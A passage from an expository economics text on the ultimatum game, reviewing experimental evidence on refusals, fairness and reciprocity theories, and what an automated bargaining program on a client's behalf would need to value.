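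The electricity company is better protected than the phone company. It knows its own figure and sees the payment before it answers, so it never regrets accepting. It has ex-post individual rationality, which means that taking part leaves it no worse off, whatever the facts turn out to be. The phone company has only interim individual rationality, which means that it is no worse off on average, given what it knows at the time. With more than two possible repair orders, the phone company may pay for an order that the electricity company would have chosen anyway.

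"This leaves me no worse off" can therefore mean no worse off on average (the interim test) or no worse off in every outcome (the ex-post test). An acquirer who pays 80 for the company worth either 30 or 130 breaks even on average but loses 50 half the time, so the deal passes the interim test and fails the ex-post test. A responder who can tolerate occasional losses may be content with interim protection, but she has it only if she accounts for the proposer's information when she estimates the average. An acceptance constraint based on a poor value estimate provides neither kind of protection.

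### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

In the electricity example, the phone company's preferred order would always produce a higher total, but its best offer fails half the time. Better rules can reduce such losses but generally can't eliminate them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. The possible valuations form continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale would be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no trading procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

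- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- Each side does best by acting on its true valuation, given that the other does too.
- Each side expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No outside party has to add money.

For example, suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer makes a single offer. A buyer who values the object at b does best to offer b/2, and the seller accepts if she values it at less than that. They trade a quarter of the time, although trade would be worthwhile half the time. Their average combined gain is 12.50, compared with 16.67 if every worthwhile trade took place. The buyer gives up some good trades to get a better price on the rest.

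Abeliuk and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to one-way games by showing that a perfect procedure for those games would also solve the seller's and buyer's problem. Designers can avoid this limit only by dropping a requirement. Some procedures achieve every worthwhile trade but may need outside money, while others balance the budget but may leave a participant worse off for taking part. In their model, having the proposer commit in advance to a series of offers is no more efficient than allowing a single offer.

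An acceptance constraint keeps the participation requirement, so two sides with private information and no subsidy will miss some good deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the possible gain different players miss in practice. Groups of three traded colored chips whose values were mostly private. One kind of player was a program that calculated which responders would probably accept each trade, proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and revised its beliefs after every answer. Other players often refused its proposals, but groups of these programs still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest total gain that would leave no one worse off. In the version with three kinds of chips, groups of people achieved 59 percent. The programs traded only with copies of themselves, which accept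 any trade that brings them a gain, so the result does not show how well such aggressive offers would work with people.

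## How people respond to low offers

In the standard solution, the responder accepts any positive offer, but people have regularly turned down real money in more than forty years of experiments. How often they do so depends on the size of the offer, who is playing, and how much money is at stake.

### The first experiment

In the 1982 experiment by Güth and colleagues, 21 pairs of inexperienced players each divided a sum of 4 to 10 German marks. The average offer was 37 percent of the money, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Seven of the 21 proposers offered an equal split, which was the most common offer. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

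When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Proposers had moved toward the standard solution, but responders had not. Five refusals are too few to conclude much more.

Some economists suspected that the result was peculiar to the one-round game, or that players needed practice. In 1985, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton added a second round in which the responder could make an offer, but with only a quarter of the money left. They concluded that backward induction predicts behavior reasonably well outside the one-round game, especially after a little learning. Güth and Tietz then tried second rounds with a tenth or nine tenths of the money left, where backward induction predicts that one player will get only a tenth of the original sum. Güth and Kocher recall that players never agreed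 on that division. A later experiment tracked which figures players looked up on their screens. Players made their first offers before checking how much money would be left in later rounds, so they can't have been reasoning backward from those amounts.

### What the averages hide

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, leaving out games played for imaginary money. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum being divided, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers.

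The second figure understates how often people refuse low offers. Proposers seldom make such offers, so the average mostly reflects offers that nearly everyone accepts.

Refusals also depend on when the responder has to decide. In most experiments she sees the offer first, but in others she states the lowest offer she would accept before seeing it. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that, with offer size held constant, the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders decided in advance. Perhaps some people who plan to refuse a low offer would accept it once the money is in front of them, which is roughly Selten's point about empty threats. But the comparison is between different experiments with different subjects, so it is only suggestive.

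*Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports results, first published in 2020, from a much larger classroom dataset of 6,505 pairs of students in ten countries and regions, all using the same online platform. The average offer was 36.8 out of 100, and responders accepted 64 percent of offers.

That is more than twice the refusal rate in the meta-analysis, possibly because most of the classes did not play for money. In a small subset that did (108 observations), the average offer was 47.2 and responders accepted 91.7 percent of offers. But the subset appears to come from a single college, and offers that high would have raised acceptance even without real money.

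In the classroom data, acceptance rises with the offer and then jumps to 94 percent at an equal split, a pattern that smaller experiments miss. In one-shot games the jump is 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on which curve Lin and colleagues fit to the data. A responder who would accept 50 points but refuses 49 gives up 49 points because the offer is one point short of an equal split.

### An acceptance table

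In his analysis of the game, Yudkowsky uses acceptance rates from Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. They showed each of 306 students at a Californian university 20 offers from a 10-dollar pot, four each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars. The students read that every offer came from a different earlier participant, and that a few students, chosen at random, would be paid according to their answers.

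| Offer | Accepted | Proposer keeps | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $9 | $1.80 | $0.80 |
| $2 | 27% | $8 | $2.16 | $1.46 |
| $3 | 45% | $7 | $3.15 | $1.65 |
| $4 | 79% | $6 | $4.74 | $0.84 |
| $5 | 96% | $5 | $4.80 | $0.20 |

The proposer's average gain is the amount he keeps multiplied by the acceptance rate. If he offers 4 dollars instead of 5, he keeps a dollar more but is refused more often. He would break even if 80 percent of these offers were accepted, and 79 percent were. His average gain is therefore 6 cents lower, a difference well within sampling error. Offering 3 dollars instead of 4 lowers it by another 1.59 dollars. The standard solution's offer of 1 dollar earns him 1.80 dollars on average, less than half of what he gets from an equal split.

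A program bound only by the acceptance constraint would offer these students a dollar or nothing, and four out of five of them would refuse the dollar.

If every offer had counted, the students too would have given up a lot by refusing, an average of $19.80 each out of a possible $60.

These rates vary between studies. In an earlier study, Calvillo and Burgeno gave 184 students from the same university a single offer of 2 dollars out of 10, and 54 percent accepted it, twice the rate in the table. At that rate, a proposer who offers 2 dollars earns 4.35 dollars on average, not far below what an equal split earns. The students in the table also saw offers of 4 and 5 dollars, which may have made the 2-dollar offers look worse.

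*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) also mixed equal and unequal offers and found a similar pattern. Of 403 psychology students in Belgium dividing 10 euros, 11 percent accepted 1 euro, 17 percent accepted 2, 45 percent accepted 3 and 98 percent accepted 5 (nobody was offered 4).

The best offer also depends on who is responding. Calvillo and Burgeno gave students a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. (For example, if a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) By Yudkowsky's reading of their graph, the highest scorers accepted 92 percent of 4-dollar offers and 99 percent of 5-dollar offers. With these responders, a proposer earns 5.52 dollars on average by offering 4 dollars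 and 4.95 by offering 5, so the lower offer is better for the proposer.

### Differences between societies

Most of these subjects were students. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found much larger differences. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was 26 percent. Offers were higher in societies where people relied more on markets.

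In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a unit of an economics textbook, suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favor, or did not want the social debt that comes with a large gift. If the second explanation is right, accepting had a downside that the experimenters' payoffs left out, and a proposer who looked only at the money would have overestimated how much these offers benefited the responder.

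The same unit compares Kenyan farmers with students in the United States, using data that Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. The gains below are percentages of the pie.

| Offer | Farmers who accept | Gain from offering it to farmers | Students who accept | Gain from offering it to students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
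| 30% | 52% | 36 | 85% | 60 |
| 40% | 96% | 58 | 90% | 54 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

In both groups, the most common offer was also the most profitable: 40 percent among the farmers and 30 percent among the students. We would expect selfish proposers who know their own community to make these offers, although a sense of fairness could also have led the farmers to offer 40 percent. A proposer who moved from one group to the other would have to learn again which offers are profitable. Offering 10 percent earns slightly more than an equal split when the responders are students, but nothing when they are farmers.

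Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, so the convention that an indifferent responder says yes would have failed every time.

Rural Missourians who played the same game refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers, and almost every Missourian proposer offered half. The table is therefore not a reliable comparison of Kenya with the United States.

Comparisons between cities have given conflicting results. In 1991, Roth and colleagues ran a market game and an ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. People behaved similarly in the market game everywhere, but ultimatum offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. Buchan and colleagues later compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found higher offers in Tokyo. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that an experiment in only one city per country can't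 separate the effect of the country from that of the city.

When they grouped their 75 results by region, they found no significant differences in offers, but responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, and responders in the western United States refused less often than those in the east. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that 87 percent of the variation in average offers between their ten regions reflects real differences rather than chance, and they found that acceptance rates for a given offer varied little. The differences in offers are partly due to teaching, since the Spanish students, who made the lowest offers, were all taking game theory.

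The classroom data have the advantage of identical screens and instructions everywhere, while the meta-analysis covers a wider range of people. Together, they give little reason to use someone's nationality to predict the lowest offer they will accept.

### Larger stakes

People who refuse 2 dollars give up little, so economists wondered early on whether they would still refuse low offers when more money was at stake. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia with pies of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. With larger pies, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers offered about the same share as before. Most other studies of the time found the same, according to Oosterbeek and colleagues. In their own data, the average offer was less than 6 percentage points lower for the largest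 pie than for the smallest.

Responders in the meta-analysis seemed to care more about their share of the pie than about the dollar amount. Making the pie 48 percent larger reduced refusals by about as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. With the average pie of about 37 dollars and an offer of 40 percent, the larger pie would give the responder an extra 7 dollars, while the higher share would give them an extra 37 cents.

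High-stakes experiments produce little evidence on how people respond to low offers if proposers keep offering about 40 percent. List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, therefore designed their experiment to produce low offers at every pie size. According to Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, 916 people in villages in northeast India played for one of four pies, from 20 rupees (about 1.6 hours of local wages) to 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours). Turning down a tenth of the pie cost a responder about ten minutes' pay at the smallest stakes and about 160 hours' pay, or four full working weeks, at the largest.

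As the sum to be split grew, proposers offered a smaller share, and responders became less likely to refuse the same share. List and colleagues report that refusal rates approached zero, which no earlier experiment had found. A 2007 study in Taiwan also found lower offers and fewer refusals of unfair offers as the stakes rose.

The main criticism concerns how the experimenters obtained so many low offers. They told proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. This wording may make accepting seem like the correct choice. If responders knew about it, some may have accepted offers they would otherwise have refused. They may also have blamed the proposer less for following what sounded like advice.

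The wording probably lowered refusals overall. But the experimenters used it at every pie size, so it can't easily explain why refusals fell as the pie grew, unless people followed the hint more readily when more money was involved. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Larney and colleagues (2019) cautioned that the sample was too small to show whether the pattern holds for people in general.

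Refusal rates from 10-dollar games are a poor guide to how people would respond to an offer for a house or a company, because the same percentage may be much easier to refuse when it amounts to only a few dollars.

### One refusal, several possible motives

A responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 either cares about something besides the money or has made a mistake. She may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or she may want to punish him for choosing that split. She may be following a habit that serves her well with people she will meet again, or she may not have understood the game. Any of these could lead her to refuse 2 dollars and accept 5, so we can't tell from those choices alone why she refused.

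The evidence counts against some versions of these explanations. In Osborne's exercise, a responder who dislikes inequality values an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 at −1, so she refuses it. If every amount is multiplied by a thousand, she values the offer at −1,000 and should still refuse. If people stop refusing low offers when the pie is large enough, their dislike of inequality can't simply grow in proportion to the money.

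Confusion is harder to rule out as an explanation for refusals, because about 4 percent of the answers in the acceptance table turned down an equal split. Calvillo and Burgeno found that students with high test scores accepted more offers of every size, and the difference was not especially large for low offers. They suggest that low scorers may not have understood that accepting always paid more than refusing. But test scores explained only about 2 percent of the variation in answers. In the Belgian experiment, high scorers accepted more unequal offers, but scores made no difference to how people answered equal ones. A general misunderstanding of the game would have affected both. Güth and Kocher also argue that mistakes could explain why people refuse low offers more often than high ones, but not why so many refuse substantial amounts.

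Separating the remaining motives requires experiments that keep the offer fixed and vary something else, such as whether a person or a computer chose it, or whether the proposer loses their share if the responder refuses.

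## Why people refuse: fairness, intentions and emotion

As Osborne's exercise showed, a responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 may be maximizing as consistently as someone who cares only about money. It is harder to tell what she objects to, because a low offer is unequal, reflects badly on the proposer, and tends to make people angry.

### A dislike of unequal shares

The best-known theory comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They call it inequity aversion. Let the pie be 1 and the responder's share s, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s. If s is below one half, she ends up behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth

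s − α(1 − 2s)

to her, where α measures how much she minds each dollar of the gap. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and therefore with no gap, so it is worth 0. She accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the responder's acceptance threshold is a quarter of the pie, and with α = 1 it is a third. The threshold never reaches one half, however large α is. She may dislike being ahead too, but Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, so she accepts any offer of half or more.

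Equivalently, a responder with a given α will give up a dollar if that costs the proposer more than (1 + α)/α dollars. Refusing 2 dollars out of 10 costs the proposer 8, or 4 for each dollar the responder gives up, so she will refuse if α is above one third.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of α to match the results of ultimatum experiments. The last two columns show what happens if a selfish proposer offers exactly the threshold in that row.

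| α | Share of people | Threshold | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

The proposer's best offer is a third of the pie. For offers of 1 to 5 dollars out of 10, the distribution in Fehr and Schmidt's model implies acceptance rates of 30, 30, 60, 90 and 100 percent. The rates among Calvillo and Burgeno's Californian students were 3 to 15 percentage points lower at every offer size. The model matches how acceptance rises with the offer, but this is weak evidence for it because Fehr and Schmidt fitted it to this kind of data.

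Competition changes what people offer and what they accept. Roth and colleagues ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries, the winning offer reached the whole amount within about six rounds. In another experiment, one proposer faced five competing responders. By the fifth round, 71 percent of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero.

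Inequity aversion also predicts that these players will act as if they were completely selfish. Disliking inequality is a reason to refuse only when refusing makes the outcome more equal, and it doesn't if another responder is going to accept. In that case, even someone who hates inequality may as well try to get the money. With the distribution in the table, the chance that at least one of five responders has an α of 0 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

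Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) developed a similar theory in which the responder cares about her own money and her share of the total, and likes an equal share best. They treat a refusal, which leaves nothing to share, as an equal split. In the ordinary game, the two theories make nearly the same predictions.

Bolton and Ockenfels' theory and Fehr and Schmidt's theory make different predictions when a refusal destroys only part of the pie. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) describes an experiment by Suleiman in which refusing destroyed a fraction λ of both players' shares. With λ = 0.8, refusing a 9–1 split left the proposer with 1.80 dollars and the responder with 0.20. Under Bolton and Ockenfels' theory, the responder should never refuse here, because she would have less money and still only a tenth of the total. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts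 that she will refuse the same offers as in the usual game, because refusing shrinks her money and the gap between the players by the same proportion. Proposers offered more as λ rose. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's theory better, since a selfish proposer who expects some refusals loses more from each one when λ is higher.

### One offer, four refusal rates

Both theories depend only on how much each player ends up with. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether that is enough to explain why people refuse. In all but one version of their experiment, the proposer chose between two splits of 10. One was always 8/2, with 8 for the proposer, and the other varied. In the remaining version, 8/2 was the only option.

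Two later papers, *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) and *On the Nature of Reciprocity* (Nicklisch and Wolff, 2011), report the refusal rates. Falk and Fischbacher also asked 111 students in Zurich to rate, from −100 to +100, how kind an 8/2 split was, given what else the other person could have done.

| What else the proposer could offer | Responders who refused 8/2 | Kindness rating of 8/2 |
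|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −71 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −48 |
| Nothing else | 18% | −32 |
| 10/0 | 9% | −9 |

(The choices in the two studies do not match perfectly. For the rating in the top row, 2/8 was also possible, and for the one in the bottom row, so was 9/1.)

A responder who cares only about the final division should give the same answer in every row, since the offer is always 2 for her and 8 for the proposer. But people refused it about five times as often when the proposer could have split the money equally as when he could only have offered less. In the second row, he could have been more generous only by putting himself as far behind as he was now ahead, and fewer people blamed him for not doing that.

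But intentions can't be the whole explanation either. When the proposer had no choice, responders could infer nothing about his intentions from the offer, yet 18 percent still refused it. Falk and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory alone fits the data.

### Answering unkindness with unkindness

Rabin (1993) gave the first precise account of how intentions could matter. In his theory, a player judges how kind an action is by comparing what it gives her with the midpoint of what the other player could have given her. If she judges it unkind, she gains from being unkind in return. The theory covers only two players who choose without seeing each other's moves, and it allows many equilibria, including some in which the responder gets more than half.

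Falk and Fischbacher adapted the idea to games in which players take turns. Suppose the proposer offers a share c of less than one half, and everyone expects the responder to accept it with probability p. Accepting earns her c. Refusing gives her a satisfaction of

ρ × p(1 − 2c) × (1 − c).

Here ρ is the strength of her wish to reciprocate. The middle term is the offer's unkindness, which is how much more the proposer expects to get than she does. The last term is what her refusal costs him. If she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, the two options must be equally good, which gives

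p = c/(ρ(1 − 2c)(1 − c)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When the proposer had no friendlier option, the unkindness counts only at a fraction ε. With ρ = 2 and ε = 0.2, she accepts a tenth of the pie 7 percent of the time if he chose that offer freely and 35 percent of the time if he had no choice. For a fifth of the pie, the figures are 21 and 100 percent.

This does better than a theory of outcomes alone, but the full version of the model still predicts the same refusal rate in the last three rows of the table, because it assumes that demanding 2/8 of the proposer is unreasonable. The actual rates fall from 27 to 9 percent.

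People may also respond to what an offer reveals about the proposer. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (2006) proposes that people become angry at anyone who lacks even slight altruism. A proposer who picks 8/2 over 5/5 fails that standard, but one who picks 8/2 over 10/0 meets it by giving up 2 dollars for a stranger. This explains the bottom row well, but it is less able to explain why 18 percent refused an offer that nobody had chosen.

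### Offers from machines and refusals that hurt nobody else

Blount (1995) removed the proposer's intentions by letting chance pick the division, though the other player still received the rest of the money. The smallest amount people would accept out of 10 dollars averaged 2.91 dollars when the proposer chose the split and 1.20 dollars when chance did. Falk and Fischbacher point out that some people still refused very unequal random offers, just as some did in the game where the proposer had no alternative.

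Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people answer offers in a brain scanner, and told them that some offers came from people and others from a computer. The participants refused low offers from people more often than low offers from the computer. This result is usually taken as evidence about intentions, but it separates intentions from inequality less well than Blount's does. When a computer proposes, no person gets the 8 dollars, so a responder who cared only about inequality between people would also accept more of the computer's offers.

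The impunity game instead removes the effect of a refusal on the proposer, who keeps his share whatever the responder does. All the theories so far predict that she will accept. For Fehr and Schmidt's responder, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth −α(1 − s), because she gets nothing and he still has 1 − s. Accepting is better by s(1 + α), so the more she dislikes inequality, the more reason she has to take the money. A responder who wants to punish the proposer has no reason to refuse, since refusing doesn't reduce his payoff.

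Bolton and Zwick (1995) studied a game in which responders could not punish proposers by refusing. Proposers chose between an equal and a lopsided split and mostly took the lopsided one, and responders almost always accepted. Bolton and Zwick concluded that people refuse in the ordinary game mainly to punish.

Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) got a very different result. In their ordinary ultimatum game, 60 to 70 percent of responders refused unfair offers. In the impunity game, 30 to 40 percent still refused, and the rate was about the same when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. These responders gave up money and made the outcome more unequal without punishing the proposer or, when the refusal was private, even sending a message. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that anger commits people to behaving consistently, which protects their integrity and reputation over time even though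 it gains them nothing in the case at hand.

If so, around half of the refusals in the ordinary game might be explained without inequity aversion or a wish to punish. This inference is rough, because people who refuse in the impunity game may have several motives for refusing in the ordinary game. But a theory in which responders consider only final payoffs cannot explain why they refuse in the impunity game.

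### Anger and self-control

If people refuse because they are angry, they should refuse less once they have calmed down. Grimm and Mengel (2011) showed responders a low offer and made some of them wait about ten minutes before answering. Responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers without the delay and 60 to 80 percent with it. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites this result alongside a finding by Sutter and colleagues that time pressure makes people refuse more.

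The delay did not change the money, the inequality or the proposer's alternatives, so a fixed taste for fairness can't explain the difference. Either the taste weakens as anger subsides, or people who refuse at once act against what they would prefer on reflection.

If refusing an unfair offer is a failure of self-control, drunk people should refuse more often, and Morewedge, Krishnamurti and Ariely (2014) found that they do. However, alcohol also narrows attention, so it may have made the unfairness harder to ignore without weakening restraint. Calvillo and Burgeno, and separately De Neys and colleagues, found that students who did well on tests of reflection accepted more often, which also fits the self-control account.

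An experiment by Knoch and colleagues (2006) suggests instead that turning down the money takes self-control. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. Their subjects still called low offers from people very unfair, but refused them less often. Sanfey and colleagues' scans are compatible with both views. Low offers from people produced more activity in the insula, a region associated with disgust, and subjects with the strongest response refused most often, but this correlation doesn't show whether the feeling caused the refusals.

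I think the delay experiment is the strongest evidence that emotion matters, because the effect is large and the experimenters controlled the delay. The evidence on self-control is too mixed to settle whether people refuse on impulse or by resisting an impulse to accept. A refusal produced by anger isn't necessarily irrational, because people also get angry about things they would still object to the next day.

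### The regret account

*Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?*, by Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, gives an explanation that doesn't assume people care about fairness. In this theory, refusing makes sense if the responder regrets losing the offer less than the proposer regrets not having offered more. The responder then has a chance of pushing the proposer toward a better offer.

In the game where he can offer 8/2 or 5/5, suppose she accepts 8/2 with probability p. If he keeps offering 8/2, her refusals cost her 2 − 2p on average compared with always accepting. He gets 8p on average when he could have had 5 for certain, so he loses 5 − 8p. His loss is larger than hers if p is below one half, so she can put pressure on him by refusing more than half the time.

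If his only alternative is 2/8, he would get 2 by switching, so his loss is 2 − 8p. This is never larger than hers, and refusing can't put pressure on him. The theory therefore explains why people refuse 8/2 less often in that game. But it assumes that responders never refuse the best offer the proposer can make. In fact, 18 percent refused 8/2 when it was the only possible offer, and 9 percent refused it when the alternative was 10/0.

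Theories based on regret and fairness predict different behavior when one player is much richer. According to the regret theory, the richer player can demand more because she can bear larger losses, while a concern for fairness gives her no reason to. Aleksanyan and colleagues propose experiments to test this difference but report none. Their theory also requires that the proposer can make a better offer later, so it can explain a refusal in a one-shot game only as a habit carried over from other situations.

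### Can a taste for fairness explain anything at all?

A critic can object that any choice looks rational if the theorist can invent a preference for it. Binmore and Shaked (2010) made a more precise version of this objection to Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. The model includes selfishness as the special case in which nobody minds inequality, so it must fit at least as well as the selfish model if the modeler sets its parameters after seeing the data. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their distribution of preferences without formally estimating it.

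The complaint about fitting is fair, but the theory can still be tested by fixing its parameters and predicting behavior in a new game, and some of those predictions have failed. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that people will give either nothing or half. In one experiment they cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. They acknowledge this and suggest that the dislike of being ahead could grow along a curve, rather than a straight line, as the payoff gap widens. That corrects the prediction but also lets the model fit a wider range of results.

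They also called for experiments that follow the same people through several games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, did this with four games. They found that inequity aversion predicted behavior much better for the group than for individuals, so a model can get the overall refusal rate right while being wrong about who refuses.

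Nicklisch and Wolff designed a game in which theories of fairness and reciprocity predict different behavior. The proposer divides 12 euros. If the responder refuses, she keeps a fixed fraction of her offer and decides how much the proposer gets, at no further cost to herself. Suppose she refuses an offer of 4 and keeps 2. If she dislikes inequality, she should leave him with 2 as well, but under most reciprocity models, a responder who wants to repay unkindness should leave him with 0, even if he was only slightly unkind, because being harsher costs her nothing.

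Inequity aversion explained the behavior of 16 to 17 percent of the 153 responders, and the usual reciprocity models explained 18 to 38 percent, depending on the fraction of the offer a responder kept after refusing it. Fewer than 10 percent simply maximized their money. Many of the rest varied the punishment with the offer, leaving the proposer more when he had offered more, but not an equal amount. People also punished more harshly when refusing cost them a larger part of the offer, which none of the models had predicted.

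Even where inequity aversion fits people's refusals, their motive may be less fair-minded than the name suggests. A responder who minds being behind and one who enjoys lowering the other player's payoff will both refuse 2 dollars out of 10. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, treat both motives as spite. They add a moral concern, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A person with this concern dislikes demanding more than she would offer, because two people who both did so could never make a deal.

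In this model, people with any spite refuse some positive offers, but moral concern alone never leads anyone to refuse one. Among people with only a little spite, though, those with stronger moral concern refuse more offers. When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted the model to experimental data, it predicted refusals from people who would give either nothing or a lot in the dictator game. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone would treat others fairly.

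Some people will also pay to punish unfairness toward a stranger. In an experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's later survey, one player had 100 tokens to share with a second player who had none. A third player had 50 tokens and could spend one to reduce the first player's total by three. When the first player gave away less than half, about 60 percent of the third players punished. They seem to have been defending a norm, but they usually also had fewer tokens than the first player, so envy could explain some of the punishment.

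### What an artificial responder is meant to value

A program has no fairness preferences unless its training or its designer gives it some. Whether it should refuse depends on whose interests it serves. In the earlier example of three possible deals, the proposer gets 4 and the partner gets 3 if there is no deal. Deal A gives them 12 and 3, and deal B gives them 9 and 5. A partner that counts only its own payoff accepts A.

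Suppose the partner acts for a client with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. No deal is worth 3 − α to the client, A is worth 3 − 9α, and B is worth 5 − 4α. A is worse than no deal for any α above 0, while B is at least as good as no deal if α is at most two thirds. With α = 0.5, the same search under the same acceptance constraint would produce B. With α = 1, it would find no acceptable deal, and the client would give up a gain of 2 to avoid falling further behind. Being no worse off is still a sufficient reason to accept, provided that "worse off" covers everything the client cares about.

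The proposer's intentions are harder to build into the program. A client who reciprocates might accept A if it was the only deal possible but refuse it if the proposer had passed over B. The value of A then depends on which deals the proposer passed over, but the program's value function takes only the resulting commitments as input. The designer would have to add the proposer's other options to that input.

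If the client gets angry, the designer also has to decide whether the program should give the answer the client would give at once or the one they would give after ten minutes. No experiment can settle that, but the designer could ask the client in advance. The problem doesn't arise for a program that buys parts for a company interested only in profit. That program should take the 2 dollars if refusing is worth nothing and the answer won't affect any other deal.

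## Refusal in repeated games and evolving populations

A responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 loses 2 dollars today. If she will meet the same proposer again, her refusal may raise his later offers. Whether the higher offers make up for the loss depends on how much they rise, how soon, and how many are still to come.

### What a refusal has to earn back

Suppose two players divide 10 dollars every round, without end, and the proposer has been offering 2. If the responder refuses once, he will offer 5 from the next round on. The refusal costs her 2 now and gains her 3 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, her later gains are worth

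3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ/(1 − δ)

today. This is more than 2 when 3δ is more than 2 − 2δ, so refusing pays if δ is above 0.4.

Few proposers raise their offers so quickly. If the proposer does so only after k refusals in a row, refusing is worthwhile only if δᵏ > 0.4, which requires a δ above 0.74 for three refusals and 0.91 for ten. If a refusal has only an even chance of making him raise his offer, and the responder refuses just once, δ has to be above 0.57. If only one round remains after the refusal, δ has to be above two thirds even if he is certain to raise his offer.

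Endless repetition can also make the responder's threat to refuse low offers credible, which it isn't in the one-shot game. Suppose the proposer offers 5 as long as she has never accepted less, and 0 forever once she has. If he tries an offer of 4, accepting brings her 4 now and nothing afterward, while refusing brings nothing now and 5 in every later round. She does better to refuse if δ is above 4/9, so refusing anything less than half is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Accepting every offer is part of another, so a responder can't count on a tough reputation just because the game is endless.

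Refusing an offer can improve later ones only if the proposer notices the refusal, understands what provoked it, remembers it, and adapts. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much the proposer is claiming. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the proposer sees the same signal, but may be unable to if the signal is private. Two programs with private value estimates could easily face this problem, because the proposer may be unable to tell whether a refusal is a punishment or the result of an estimation error.

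### A known last round

Now suppose that the game lasts exactly 20 rounds, and that both players know this and know that the other cares only about money. Round 20 is an ordinary ultimatum, so the responder will accept any offer. Refusing in round 19 can't improve the offer in round 20, so she will accept any offer in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. She therefore gains nothing from a reputation for refusing, and this is true for any fixed number of rounds that both players know in advance.

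Selten described this problem in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. A chain with shops in many towns might want to start a price war with its first rival to deter the rest, but by backward induction it has no reason to fight in the last town, and therefore none in any earlier one. The exact solver of Benac and colleagues likewise takes no account of past refusals, so a partner could not get better offers later by refusing earlier ones.

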